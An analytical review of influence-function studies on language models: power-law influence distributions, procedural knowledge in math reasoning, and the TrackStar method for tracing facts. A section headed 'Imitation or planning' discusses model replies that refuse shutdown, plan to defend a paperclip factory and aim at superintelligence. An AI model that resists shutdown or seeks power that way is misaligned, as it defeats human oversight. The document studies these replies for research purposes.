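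They also prove that the method works in a simplified one-layer transformer. A reduced version with one couple shows the idea. Let the rows of a matrix stand for the answers Alice and Bob, and the columns for the same two names in the question. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the lower-left entry to 1, and the identity statements set both diagonal entries to 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

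The unknown $x$ is the link from Bob back to Alice. In this model, gradient descent tends toward the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The sum is about 2.24 when $x = 0$ and exactly 2 when $x = 1$, so training fills in the reverse link on its own. Without the identity statements, the diagonal entries are zero and the sum is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$. The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposite directions, which Ma and colleagues treat as an idealization of what pretraining teaches. Real models meet that assumption only approximately, and about half of the answers to reversed questions were still wrong.

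## How many documents a response depends on

A document can rank first among millions and still account for very little of a response. The concentration of influence is the share of total positive influence that comes from the highest-scoring documents. Grosse and colleagues measured it in 2023 and found that a few documents score far above the rest, but no small group accounts for most of the influence.

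### The power-law tail

Using the 52-billion-parameter model, they scanned more than 5 million documents and fitted several kinds of distribution to the 500 highest scores for each of eight queries. A power law gave the best fit for most of them. In a power law, the density of scores above a threshold $x_{\min}$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, so the fraction of those scores that exceed $x$ is

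$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

The study gives this formula with $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha-1$, but also states that the $n$th moment is infinite when $\alpha$ is less than $n+1$. That is true only if $\alpha$ is the exponent of the density, so the calculations here treat $\alpha$ as that exponent.

The lowest exponent reported, 2.1, is for a query in which a user tells the assistant that it now has ten times as many parameters and asks for a plan to make paperclips. With that exponent, about 233 of the 500 documents would score at least twice the threshold, 40 at least ten times, and 3 at least a hundred times. An exponential distribution with the same 233 documents above twice the threshold would have fewer than one above ten times. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very high scores are rare, but much less rare than in more familiar distributions such as the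 exponential.

Even so, the top document would not dominate. In a typical sample of 500 from this power law, the document ranked $k$ scores about $(500/k)^{0.91}$ times the threshold. The first scores about 284 times the threshold but accounts for only 11 percent of the combined influence of the 500. The top 28 together account for half, and the millions of documents below the threshold add further influence.

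The exponent was 2.28 for the shutdown query and 2.57 for the query about the composition of water. For all three queries, the fitted distribution has an infinite standard deviation, so the standard deviation of a sample would tend to keep growing as the scan got larger and found higher scores.

The power law is a reasonable description, but it is not established. Grosse and colleagues tested the fit for each query and rejected it when the p-value was 0.1 or below. The shutdown query passed easily, with a p-value of 0.92. The water query and a query about the assistant's objective function both failed at 0.01, so the exponent for water means little. A query about the assistant's goals was at the threshold, with a p-value of 0.10, but Grosse and colleagues count only two rejections.

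In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of documents accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The average document in that group therefore had between 13 and 107 times as much positive influence as the average document outside it. But the scan covered 5 million documents, so the top 1 percent is 50,000 documents, which is far too many to call a few sources.

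Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure and suspect it understates the concentration, because it leaves out negative scores. Suppose the relevant documents contribute 10 nats, while the rest raise the probability by 100 nats and lower it by 100 nats, more or less at random. The relevant documents then account for the whole net effect but only 9 percent of the positive influence. The researchers did not know a good way to correct for this.

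### Single scores and whole replies

For the eight queries on the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the document would make the reply about 10.5 percent more likely, a small change given how unlikely any particular long reply is. The assistant's answer in the shutdown query has 58 words. If, for illustration, the model gave each word a probability of one third, the answer would have a log-probability of about −64 nats, and the extra copy would raise that by only 0.1. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned such replies from many documents collectively.

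The limit of 1 applies only to the scanned documents, though. Suppose one scanned document scores above 0.1 and the corpus is a hundred times larger than the scan. If the power law with exponent 2.1 holds throughout, about 100 documents in the corpus score above 0.1, and about 8 of those score above 1. (The formula as printed would give fewer than one above 1.) Nobody has checked whether the power law extends that far, but a sample from a heavy-tailed distribution is likely to miss the largest values.

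The scores also don't fully explain how the model learned a reply. The model may have learned much more from the first hundred documents on a subject than it would from another copy of one of them at the end of training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) found examples that greatly change the distribution of results across training runs without necessarily changing the average, and a measure of average change would miss these.

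Later work adds to the doubt about whether the scores predict the effects of changing the data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested, partly because a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. The shares of influence above are therefore estimates, and the true causal shares could be different.

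### Lower scores in the larger model

The documents that Grosse and colleagues chose to display have much lower scores for the largest model than for the smallest:

| Query | Score at 810 million | Documents known to rank higher | Score at 52 billion | Documents known to rank higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between modules | 0.681 | 1 | 0.126 | 0 |
| Clips sold in April and May | 0.411 | 5 | 0.081 | 1 |
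| Plan for making paperclips | 0.910 | 0 | 0.075 | 3 |

This suggests that influence spreads over more documents as models grow. The large model can produce these replies at least as well as the small one, so if each top document contributes less, other documents must contribute the rest.

One problem with the comparison is that the displayed documents have different ranks. The top document for the clips query on the small model scored 1.089, for example, not 0.411. The lists that the researchers gave to crowdworkers make it possible to compare documents of equal rank. These are the highest scores in each list, before any filtering:

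| Query | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bullet fired without gravity or air | 0.366 | 0.454 | 0.061 |
| Who brought the Ring to Mount Doom | 0.409 | 0.715 | 0.119 |
| How to measure inflation | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.055 |
| The first US president | 0.107 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Pay for 50 minutes of babysitting | 9.924 | 0.456 | 0.375 |
| Binary search | 0.277 | 0.066 | 0.027 |
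| Trade between modules | 0.790 | 0.637 | 0.126 |

The largest model has the lowest top score for all seven queries, so differences in rank do not explain the fall. For three of the queries, however, the top score is higher at 6.4 billion parameters than at 810 million.

A more serious problem is that a nat of estimated influence may not mean the same thing in two models. The curvature and the damping differ between models, and the estimate for the largest model uses an extra approximation. A larger model also tends to give a completion a higher probability already, which leaves less room for any document to raise it. Some of the small model's scores are not believable as absolute numbers. For example, a text about German politics has a score of 9.924 in the table. Taken literally, this means that one more copy of the text would make the babysitting calculation about 20,000 times more probable.

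Comparing scores within one list by their ratio avoids the problem of units, at least if the units differ by a constant factor. If influence were spreading out, the top document should stand out less from the ones below it. Across the seven queries, the median ratio of the first score to the sixth is almost the same at 810 million parameters (1.55) as at 52 billion (1.50). Six documents are too few to describe a distribution over millions, but there is no sign that the top of the ranking has become flatter. The result fits a general shrinking of the scores about as well as it fits a wider spread.

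The share of influence held by the top 1 percent of documents would be a better basis for comparing models, but Grosse and colleagues plotted it only for the 22-billion-parameter model. Dividing scores by the number of nats in the completion can reverse the direction of the difference between models. Ruis and colleagues divided scores this way in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) and found that they followed power laws in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, with higher scores in the larger one.

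### Famous quotations as a control

Influence could also appear widely spread because the method failed. If influence functions could not detect copying, they would give diffuse rankings even when a model was reciting its training data. Grosse and colleagues checked this with six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address, Hamlet's soliloquy and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. They scanned the training data without first filtering for documents that shared words with the passage, and the exact passages ranked highest.

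In the assistant's ordinary replies, by contrast, the researchers found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or following the flow of ideas in a whole paragraph. They examined many replies and looked at documents they had first selected for shared words, because that selection favors copies. No single document dominated the influence either.

The control makes wholesale copying an unlikely explanation for typical replies, but it is less informative about rare texts. Famous quotations appear on so many web pages that a scan of a small part of the corpus is bound to find some. The same scan could easily miss a passage that the model had memorized from two or three documents, and the search for shared words would find it only if the reply stayed close to the original wording. Grosse and colleagues accept that the model may have memorized documents in subtler ways that they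 could not detect.

The control also shows why a low score is not evidence against memorization. For the largest model, the top document for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452. The top document for the Tolstoy quotation, a review of a novel that opens with the same line, scored only 0.009. The top document for the trade query scored higher, at 0.126, although the Tolstoy line is plainly the memorized text of the two.

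The score is probably low because the probability of a completion cannot exceed 1. If the model already gives the rest of Tolstoy's sentence a probability of 0.99, its log-probability is about −0.01, so further copies can add at most about 0.01 nats. Memorization is identifiable from the content of the top documents, which repeat the passage, rather than from the size of their scores.

### Imitation or planning

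How widely influence is spread across documents matters most when the assistant sounds like a misaligned AI. *Influence functions*, an online explainer of the 2023 study, discusses two possible reasons a model might object to being shut down. The model may have generalized that staying on is a good strategy for almost any goal, or texts in which AIs object to shutdown may be common in the corpus. The difference matters a lot in practice because a model that only imitates such texts may stop objecting when the context no longer resembles them, whereas a model that plans could find new ways to avoid being shut down.

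Grosse and colleagues examined three replies from an AI assistant: a refusal to be shut down, a plan for making paperclips that includes defending the factory against attempts to stop it, and a statement that its goal is to become superintelligent. For the largest model, the most influential documents for the shutdown reply were largely science fiction about humanlike machines. For the other two replies, they were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, many of which discuss a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The researchers found no sentences in the corpus nearly identical to those in the replies. They concluded that the model was imitating at a high level of abstraction, based on descriptions in its training data of how such characters behave.

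They argue against planning on the grounds that if the model had worked out a plan from goals and subgoals, the influential training documents should have included some about complex plans, but they saw none. They call this weak evidence and concede that if the model had learned to plan from very many examples, no single example would rank highly. They then appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that imitation is enough to explain the replies, so there is no need to assume planning as well.

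The concession weakens the argument considerably. Suppose a million documents each teach a little about planning and have a score of 0.00005. Together they would contribute 50 nats, if scores could be added. A hundred articles about dangerous AI with scores of 0.08 would contribute only 8 nats, but they would fill the first hundred places in the ranking. All three replies also depend on English grammar, yet no top document stands out as a source of it, and nobody would conclude that the model has not learned any. A ranking of individual documents favors whatever is specific to a reply, such as its subject and its character, over skills that the model uses everywhere.

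The top documents also do not clearly distinguish between the two explanations. One of the top five for the paperclip query explains why an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to gain power and resources. The top document for the superintelligence query is the essay on machine self-preservation, which contains the argument that a robot cannot fetch coffee once it is dead. The same documents would rank at the top whether the model had learned to repeat their conclusions or had learned the reasoning and could apply it to a new goal.

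There is fairly good evidence that the content of these replies came from fiction and essays about AI risk. The evidence on whether the model can plan is much weaker, and the replies are a poor test of planning because a short refusal or a list of seven steps requires little of it. A fairer test would compare the total influence of all documents that contain worked-out plans with that of similar documents without them, which could reveal many small contributions in the same direction.

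## Arithmetic and slope questions: influence from documents that show a procedure

Mathematics makes it easier to tell a learned skill from imitated text, because one method solves any number of questions. A researcher can change the numbers, keep the method and check whether the same documents stay influential. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this in a study released in November 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They wanted to know whether a model that works through a problem step by step retrieves the answer to each step from memory. Ruis, the first author, had expected to find such retrieval.

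The researchers used two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 and 35 billion parameters (7B and 35B), pretrained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 math questions. The 7B model's math questions were 20 two-step calculations like (7 − 4) × 7 and 20 questions about the slope of a line. The 35B model answered the same slope questions and 20 linear equations like 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose math tasks on which a model scored at least 80 percent, and they had to restrict the questions to reach that score. For example, no answer is a fraction, and x is always positive. Each model answered half of the factual questions correctly.

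The documents were 5 million sequences of 512 tokens, about 2.5 billion tokens in all, which the researchers sampled evenly from the whole course of pretraining. The completion in each query is the model's full answer, including its working, as written by a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Because long answers have more log-probability to gain than short ones, the researchers divided each score by the information in the completion:

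$$\text{score per nat} = \frac{\text{influence score}}{-\log p(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt})}$$

A document that adds 0.1 nats to an answer of 20 nats scores 0.005, while one that adds the same amount to an answer of 5 nats scores 0.02. Before reading the top documents, the researchers also divided the scores by the size of each document's gradient, which tends to remove irrelevant documents from the top. The rankings they read therefore differ slightly from those they used to calculate correlations and totals.

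### A slope question and a JavaScript function

One query asks for the slope of the line through (79, 47) and (80, 25). The 7B model states the formula, change in y divided by change in x, then fills in the numbers and gets −22. Among the highly influential documents for slope questions is a JavaScript function that takes any two points and returns the equation of the line through them. Running the function on the points in the question shows how much the two texts have in common:

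| Step in the function | Result for these points | In the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| If x1 equals x2, return a vertical line | 79 and 80 differ, so continue | No |
| m = (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) | (25 − 47) / (80 − 79) = −22 | Yes |
| b = y1 − m · x1 | 47 + 22 · 79 = 1785 | No |
| Return y = mx + b | y = −22x + 1785 | Only the −22 |

The function contains none of the numbers in the question. It shares only one line with the answer, and that line would work equally well for any other slope question. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do a kind of task. A document can show it through a formula, code or worked steps.

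They found 20 different documents that show how to calculate a slope, 7 in code and 13 in equations. These documents appeared in the 7B model's top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions, 38 times in total, and in the 35B model's top 100 for all 20 questions, 51 times in total. Chance cannot explain this, because even if the sample contained a thousand slope procedures, a random ranking would place, on average, fewer than one of them in all 20 lists combined.

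The larger model's lists contained fewer of these documents, 8 compared with 18, so each appeared in about six lists on average instead of two. This fits the idea that larger models apply what they learn from a document more generally. The same pattern would also appear if the larger model worded its answers more uniformly.

Both models make mistakes when applying the method. When asked for the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47), the 7B model correctly reaches 19/−19. It then needlessly multiplies by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", but makes a sign error that gives the correct answer, −1. The influence scores cover the whole text, including the mistakes.

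### Correlations between questions of the same type

If a document teaches a method, it should have a similar influence on every question that needs the method. For each pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents. For the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 among slope questions and 0.06 among factual questions. For the 35B model, the average among factual questions was 0.03.

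The researchers report very small p-values for the correlations, but with 5 million documents a correlation of 0.0025 would already have a p-value of about 4 in 100 million. The size of the correlations is more informative. For each task, the researchers counted the pairs of questions with a higher correlation than any between that task and other kinds of query. Each task has 20 questions and so 190 pairs:

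| Model and task | Pairs above that level | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, two-step arithmetic | 84 | 0.96 |
| 7B, slopes | 120 | 0.88 |
| 35B, slopes | 138 | 0.96 |
| 35B, linear equations | 34 | 0.95 |

They conclude that for linear equations, superficial similarities explain most of the correlation. The other three cases support procedural knowledge.

Math questions also look more alike than factual questions do, which could make their scores correlate even without a shared method. To test this, the researchers wrote control queries that resemble the real ones but need no reasoning. One control gives the slope of a line as −22 and then asks for it. Its scores correlated with those of the real slope questions at an average of only 0.05. The factual controls also supply the answer. One, for example, gives the height of a mountain on an invented planet before asking for it.

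The controls make a purely superficial explanation unlikely, but layout clearly matters. Two slope questions whose answers differ only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another two had the same formula and the same answer, −22, but one answer had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. Two controls that need no reasoning, about children on a bus and marbles in a jar, had a correlation of 0.38. In the published examples, the highest correlations come from answers that share both method and layout, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Having the model solve the same problems in different layouts would help to separate the two effects.

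Scores did not correlate between different types of math. The researchers found no evidence that documents about linear equations helped with slopes, for example, so the procedures seem to be specific to each task.

A document's influence on one model was also almost unrelated to its influence on the other. For the 36 prompts that both models received, the average correlation between their scores was 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium that both models answered in the same words. The researchers connect this to the earlier finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related documents. That may be the reason, but scores might also differ between two models of the same size, and the researchers did not compare such a pair. Six of the slope procedures reached the top 100 for both models, so the scores agree more for the most relevant documents than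 for the sample as a whole.

### Where documents with the answer rank

The researchers then searched the top 500 documents for each query to see whether they contained the answer. They checked keyword matches in the top 100 by hand and used a larger model, Command R+, to check all 500. For math questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps were spread over several documents.

Among the factual questions that the models answered correctly, the top 500 documents contained the answer for 55 percent of the 7B model's questions and 30 percent of the 35B model's. For math questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. The gap between the two factual figures is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the 35B model's questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the 55 and 30 percent figures as a sign of how often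 influence functions miss the documents that support a fact.

For the question about the tallest mountain, documents containing the answer ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh. Some were in other languages, including a Portuguese news report about a 19-year-old who had climbed Everest. The 7.4 percent for math comes from just two questions. For one of them, (5 − 3) × 12, the second-ranked document contains 5 − 3 in a set of exercises on the order of operations. But that document was in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so it probably ranked high because of the method it shows.

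The sample did contain answers to some steps of the math questions. The researchers searched part of it and found such answers for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. One of these, a list of sums including 4 + 5 = 9, ranked 2,140th. That is still in the top 0.05 percent, so "not influential" here means only that at least 500 other documents were more influential. For one question they found answers to both steps, in documents that ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st.

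This check is strong for the 7B model's arithmetic but weak elsewhere. For the 35B model, the researchers found only seven documents with the answer to a math step, and four of them ranked in the top 0.02 percent.

Another problem is that a document can add little to text the model already finds almost certain, which is why the Tolstoy quotation scored low. Suppose a worked solution contains 12 nats of information, 11.5 from wording and layout and 0.5 from the numbers. Documents with similar wording then have much more room to raise the score than documents with the same numbers. In a short factual answer, the fact probably makes up a larger share of the information. Ruis and colleagues note that the numbers hardly seem to affect the correlations. Scoring only the tokens that state a result would show whether documents with the answers rank low because the model doesn't use them or because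 it has nothing left to learn from them.

### Code and StackExchange

StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, supplied more than ten times its expected share of the top documents for math questions. Among the top 50 documents, it supplied 50 times its expected share for the 7B model and 62 times for the 35B model. Other code sources supplied about twice their expected share further down the ranking. For factual questions, Wikipedia supplied five to six times its expected share of the top 50.

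*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* treats this as evidence that code is important for mathematical reasoning. But the same sources were just as common among the documents that most lowered the probability of the answers, and StackExchange was also overrepresented for the control queries that need no reasoning. Code clearly has a large effect on such texts, in both directions, but the source counts alone do not show that it teaches a model to reason. Papers from arXiv may be a better candidate, since they were overrepresented for the math questions and much less so for the controls.

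### Three senses in which influence can be spread out

Ruis and colleagues expected retrieval to depend heavily on a few specific documents, and general methods to depend a little on many. The results fit this expectation only in part, because "spread out" can mean three different things:

| Sense | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Score per nat of each document | Usually lower for math than for facts |
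| Concentration | Share of positive influence held by the top documents | Higher for math in the 35B model, little difference in the 7B model |
| Reuse | Whether the same documents influence several questions | Much more for slopes and arithmetic than for facts |

Influence can be weaker but more concentrated. Suppose, as an invented example, that five documents have scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03 for a factual question, and 0.02, 0.01, 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002 for a math question. Every document has less influence on the math question, but the top one accounts for half of the total there and only a quarter for the factual question. We can't tell from either list whether the same documents would be at the top for the next question.

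Influence was weaker for math questions than for factual questions at every part of the ranking in both models, and it varied less from question to question. Control queries that look like the math questions had higher and more variable scores, so appearance does not explain the difference. Among the top 50,000 documents for the shared prompts, the larger model's scores were on average 1.9 times as high as the smaller model's for factual questions and 1.3 times as high for math.

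Influence was slightly more concentrated for math questions than for factual ones. On average, the top 500 scores fell with rank as $\text{rank}^{-0.36}$ for math questions that the 35B model answered correctly, and as $\text{rank}^{-0.32}$ for factual ones, a statistically significant difference. With these exponents, the first 50 documents account for about 22 percent of the top 500's combined influence for math and 20 percent for facts. Both declines are much gentler than the steepest one in the 2023 study, where the exponent was −0.91.

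The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a model may need to see a fact many times before memorizing it, which would spread the influence over all the documents that state the fact. This would fit the 7B model's results, where answers to factual questions turned up 30 times in the top 500 documents. The other explanation is noise. For the math question with the steepest decline, the top document was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse as seen from an island in Kiribati. But the researchers point out that noise should affect factual questions as well.

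If the first explanation is right, concentration is a poor test of retrieval, because a well-memorized fact can have many sources. Reuse is better evidence of a general method, and it is the only one of the three senses that directly concerns whether a document helps with new numbers.

### Rare documents and the removal test

Ruis and colleagues raise the possibility that the models depend on rare documents that contain the answers, and that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed those documents. The top documents in the sample would then be relatively unimportant, and the opposite of the paper's conclusion would be true.

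They reply that the top documents are clearly relevant, that the sample contained many answers to individual steps but these didn't rank high, and that scores correlate between questions within a task but mostly not between control questions. They also find it implausible that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. This last argument is convincing for arithmetic, because the relevant calculations are very common. For slopes, two points with coordinates up to 100 can form about 100 million different questions, so a model could hardly have seen most of them. The sample may well have missed better documents, but those could just as easily explain the formula more clearly as contain the answers.

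It is also unclear whether influential documents cause correct answers, because the scores concern log-probability and the claim about reasoning concerns accuracy. To test the link, the researchers fine-tuned an older 7B model from Cohere on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or subtraction. They then removed some of the examples, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, and measured its accuracy on 50 questions, repeating each run five times. Accuracy was 57 percent with 2,000 random examples removed, 38 percent with the 2,000 most influential removed, and 43 percent when the researchers used the plain dot product between gradients to choose which examples to remove.

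On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy was 81 percent after the researchers removed 2,500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples at random, and 74 percent after they removed 2,500 chosen by influence. The influence scores can therefore identify examples that affect accuracy, but the researchers tested this only on fine-tuning data and on the same questions they used to compute the scores. Nobody removed the slope documents from pretraining to see whether the models could still calculate slopes.

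### Training on procedures directly

Later experiments tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure by reading it. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Ruis, generated small Python functions from loops, conditions and arithmetic, so that no model could have seen them before. They fine-tuned models on the code of 100 functions with examples of running them, then trained the models on only the code of 100 others. Finally, they asked the models for the outputs of the второй set on particular inputs, without showing the code.

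The largest open model tested, with 14 billion parameters, gave the right output 37 percent of the time. Either stage alone led to little or no success. After the first stage, training on one function's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of running it. Code worked better than an equivalent English description, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Putting the code in the prompt was still more reliable than training on it.

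This is the closest thing to a direct test of the idea behind the slope result, and it shows that a model can learn a procedure from its description only after it has learned from other cases how descriptions relate to results. The JavaScript function may therefore be useful to a model only because the corpus also contains many worked calculations. Cook and colleagues also found that training on code can have an advantage over training on examples alone. When they taught GPT-4o a new cipher from examples that mostly used a few common settings, it did worse on the other settings. Training on the cipher's code made its accuracy more even across settings.

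A JavaScript function can plausibly help with a question in English if models store the method separately from the language. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on invented algorithms in Python alone could also use them in other programming languages. The benefit of procedures is less clear on harder tasks. In *From Execution to Capability* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model learned from a stronger model's solutions to scientific problems. It solved 10 percent of unseen problems when explicit procedures had guided those solutions, 6.67 percent when they had not, and 3.33 percent before this training. Each gap between successive scores could come from a single problem.

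Those experiments all start from a pretrained model. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained models from scratch, starting with the output of simple algorithms, such as sorted lists and balanced brackets. Starting with as little as 0.1 to 0.3 percent of such data improved later training on ordinary text, code and math in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. These models needed only 55 percent of the usual web text to reach the same loss. In tests with small models, shuffling the sequences removed the benefit, so the models must have learned from the sequences' structure.

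This data is procedural in a different sense from the slope formula, since it contains an algorithm's results but doesn't explain any task. It is relevant to a question that Ruis and colleagues left open, whether some kind of data helps with many types of reasoning at once. Training on balanced brackets, for instance, raised small models' accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10 to 98 percent.

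But procedures alone are not enough. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on single facts and on chains that combine several facts. They left some facts out of all the chains, then tested whether the model could use those facts in a chain. A mixture of single facts and chains worked better than either alone. To the researchers' surprise, longer chains generally called for a larger proportion of single facts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes, from a synthetic setting, that later reinforcement learning builds on facts that pretraining has organized into procedures rather than on isolated facts.

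Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to fine-tuning data. Like Ruis and colleagues, they found that code influences answers to math questions. They also found that math examples help with code. Among math problems, difficult ones had the most influence on both math and code, while easy programming tasks were best for code. They then replaced easy math with hard math and hard code with easy code in a set of 17,000 examples, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on it. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school math contest, rose from 10 to 20 percent.

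That contest has 30 problems, so the score rose from three correct answers to six. The opposite replacements also raised the score slightly, to 13 percent. With a 14-billion-parameter model, both mixtures raised the score on the 2025 contest from 13.3 to 23.3 percent. The two mixtures differed more clearly on programming, at least for the smaller model, which scored 35.3 percent with the recommended mixture and 30.0 percent with the opposite one.

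Kou and colleagues also broke the scores down by token. In math solutions, the most influential tokens included words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore", while in code they were mainly headings and syntax. The words in math solutions could mark real steps in a method, such as checking a result or trying another approach. When the researchers removed passages where a solution reaches a correct answer and then turns to another approach, accuracy on a set of 500 math problems fell from 77.2 to 73.8 percent. Some of the influence on reasoning therefore comes from how a solution proceeds, although we can't tell from a score alone whether a word marks a useful step or is just a familiar phrase.

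## Tracing facts in models from 154 million to 8 billion parameters

A model can answer a slope question by applying a formula, but it has to learn a painter's birthplace from text that states it, or guess it from text that makes one answer likely. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared how strongly these two kinds of text influence a model. They found that text stating the fact ranks higher in larger models, which at first seems to contradict a trend toward documents that share only a theme with the query.

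Researchers at Google DeepMind trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on two passes through the English part of C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they then scored every passage in the corpus, without sampling or first filtering for shared words.

Their queries came from T-REx, a dataset that links facts to the Wikipedia sentences that state them. They chose 5,415 facts, balanced between rare and common ones, and turned each into a prompt such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with the correct answer as the completion. The three models answered prompts of this kind correctly 16.3, 28.0 and 32.4 percent of the time. Many of the queries therefore contain an answer that the model would not have given.

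### How TrackStar ranks passages

The method, called TrackStar, starts from the gradient of the loss for each passage and each query. This gradient covers all parameters except the embedding table, whereas Grosse and colleagues used only the MLP parameters.

TrackStar first divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate every comparison. This takes little extra work because the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters during training, already keeps an estimate $V$ of each entry's mean square.

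Next, random matrices compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The compressed gradients for all of C4 take up 87 terabytes, but the researchers can reuse them for any later query.

The third step corrects for curvature with a matrix $R$, built from products of the compressed gradients. When the researchers estimated $R$ from training passages alone, many of the top passages merely imitated the template of the prompt. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, estimated from the queries themselves:

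$$R = \lambda R_{\text{queries}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{training}}$$

They chose $\lambda$ to reduce the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest directions among the queries. Those directions mostly reflect what all the prompts have in common, such as the words "is located in the following country".

Finally, TrackStar scales every vector to length 1. With $P$ for the projection, $z_m$ for the passage and $z_q$ for the query, the whole calculation is

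$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{G(z_m)\cdot G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z_m)\rVert\,\lVert G(z_q)\rVert}$$

Both vectors contain $R^{-1/2}$, so their product contains $R^{-1}$, much as an influence function contains the inverse curvature. But the score is a cosine between −1 and 1, so it ranks passages and does not estimate a change in nats.

The last step matters most for passages with large gradients, such as long ones. Suppose the query's vector is (1, 0), a short sentence that states the fact has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and a long page has (3, 4). Without scaling, their dot products with the query are 0.8 and 3, so the page ranks first. Scaling changes the page's vector to (0.6, 0.8) and lowers its score to 0.6, while the sentence's score stays at 0.8. On C4, ranking without this step or the curvature correction put a passage that states the fact in the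 top ten for 1.5 percent of the queries. Adding this step alone raised the figure to 39.3 percent.

A drawback of scaling is that it also lowers the rank of long pages that state the fact once among much else. It doesn't remove every irrelevant page, either. When the model wrongly gives English as the language of the word "Présent", the third-ranked passage is a page that repeatedly states that an entry is available only in English and some other languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that many loosely related statements in one passage can add up to a high score.

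### Stating a fact and raising its probability

Chang and colleagues judged the rankings in two ways. The first is how high they place a passage that states the fact. A query scores 1 if the highest-ranked such passage is in first place, 0.5 if it is in second, 0.33 if it is in third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average score over all queries. T-REx marks which Wikipedia sentences state each fact. For C4, Chang and colleagues used a language model with 11 billion parameters to label the passages, and a manual check found about one in eight of the labels wrong.

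The second is the tail-patch test, which measures how much the probability of the correct answer changes when the finished model takes one more training step on a single retrieved passage, with the original training settings. The researchers averaged this change over the top ten passages for each query.

They compared TrackStar with BM25, a word-matching search formula that builds on TF-IDF, and with Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning. TRAK is an older gradient method. All figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model:

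| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| Plain gradient product | 0.064 | +0.35% | – | – |
| Optimizer correction and unit length only | 0.300 | +0.71% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
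| Sentences marked as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

TrackStar beats the older gradient methods on both measures. TRAK had done well in earlier work, but on a much easier task. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with only 300 distractors per query, its MRR was 0.401, compared with 0.001 when searching 19.6 million sentences.

BM25 and Gecko are much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, gives a similar result on an older set of facts. In its test on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, BM25 found 78 percent of the supporting examples in its top 50, and the best gradient method found 23 percent. The task is fairly easy for BM25, because a passage that contains both names in a fact often states the fact. The labels also favor BM25 slightly. Chang and colleagues marked some Wikipedia sentences as stating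 a fact because both names appeared in them and the surrounding abstract stated it.

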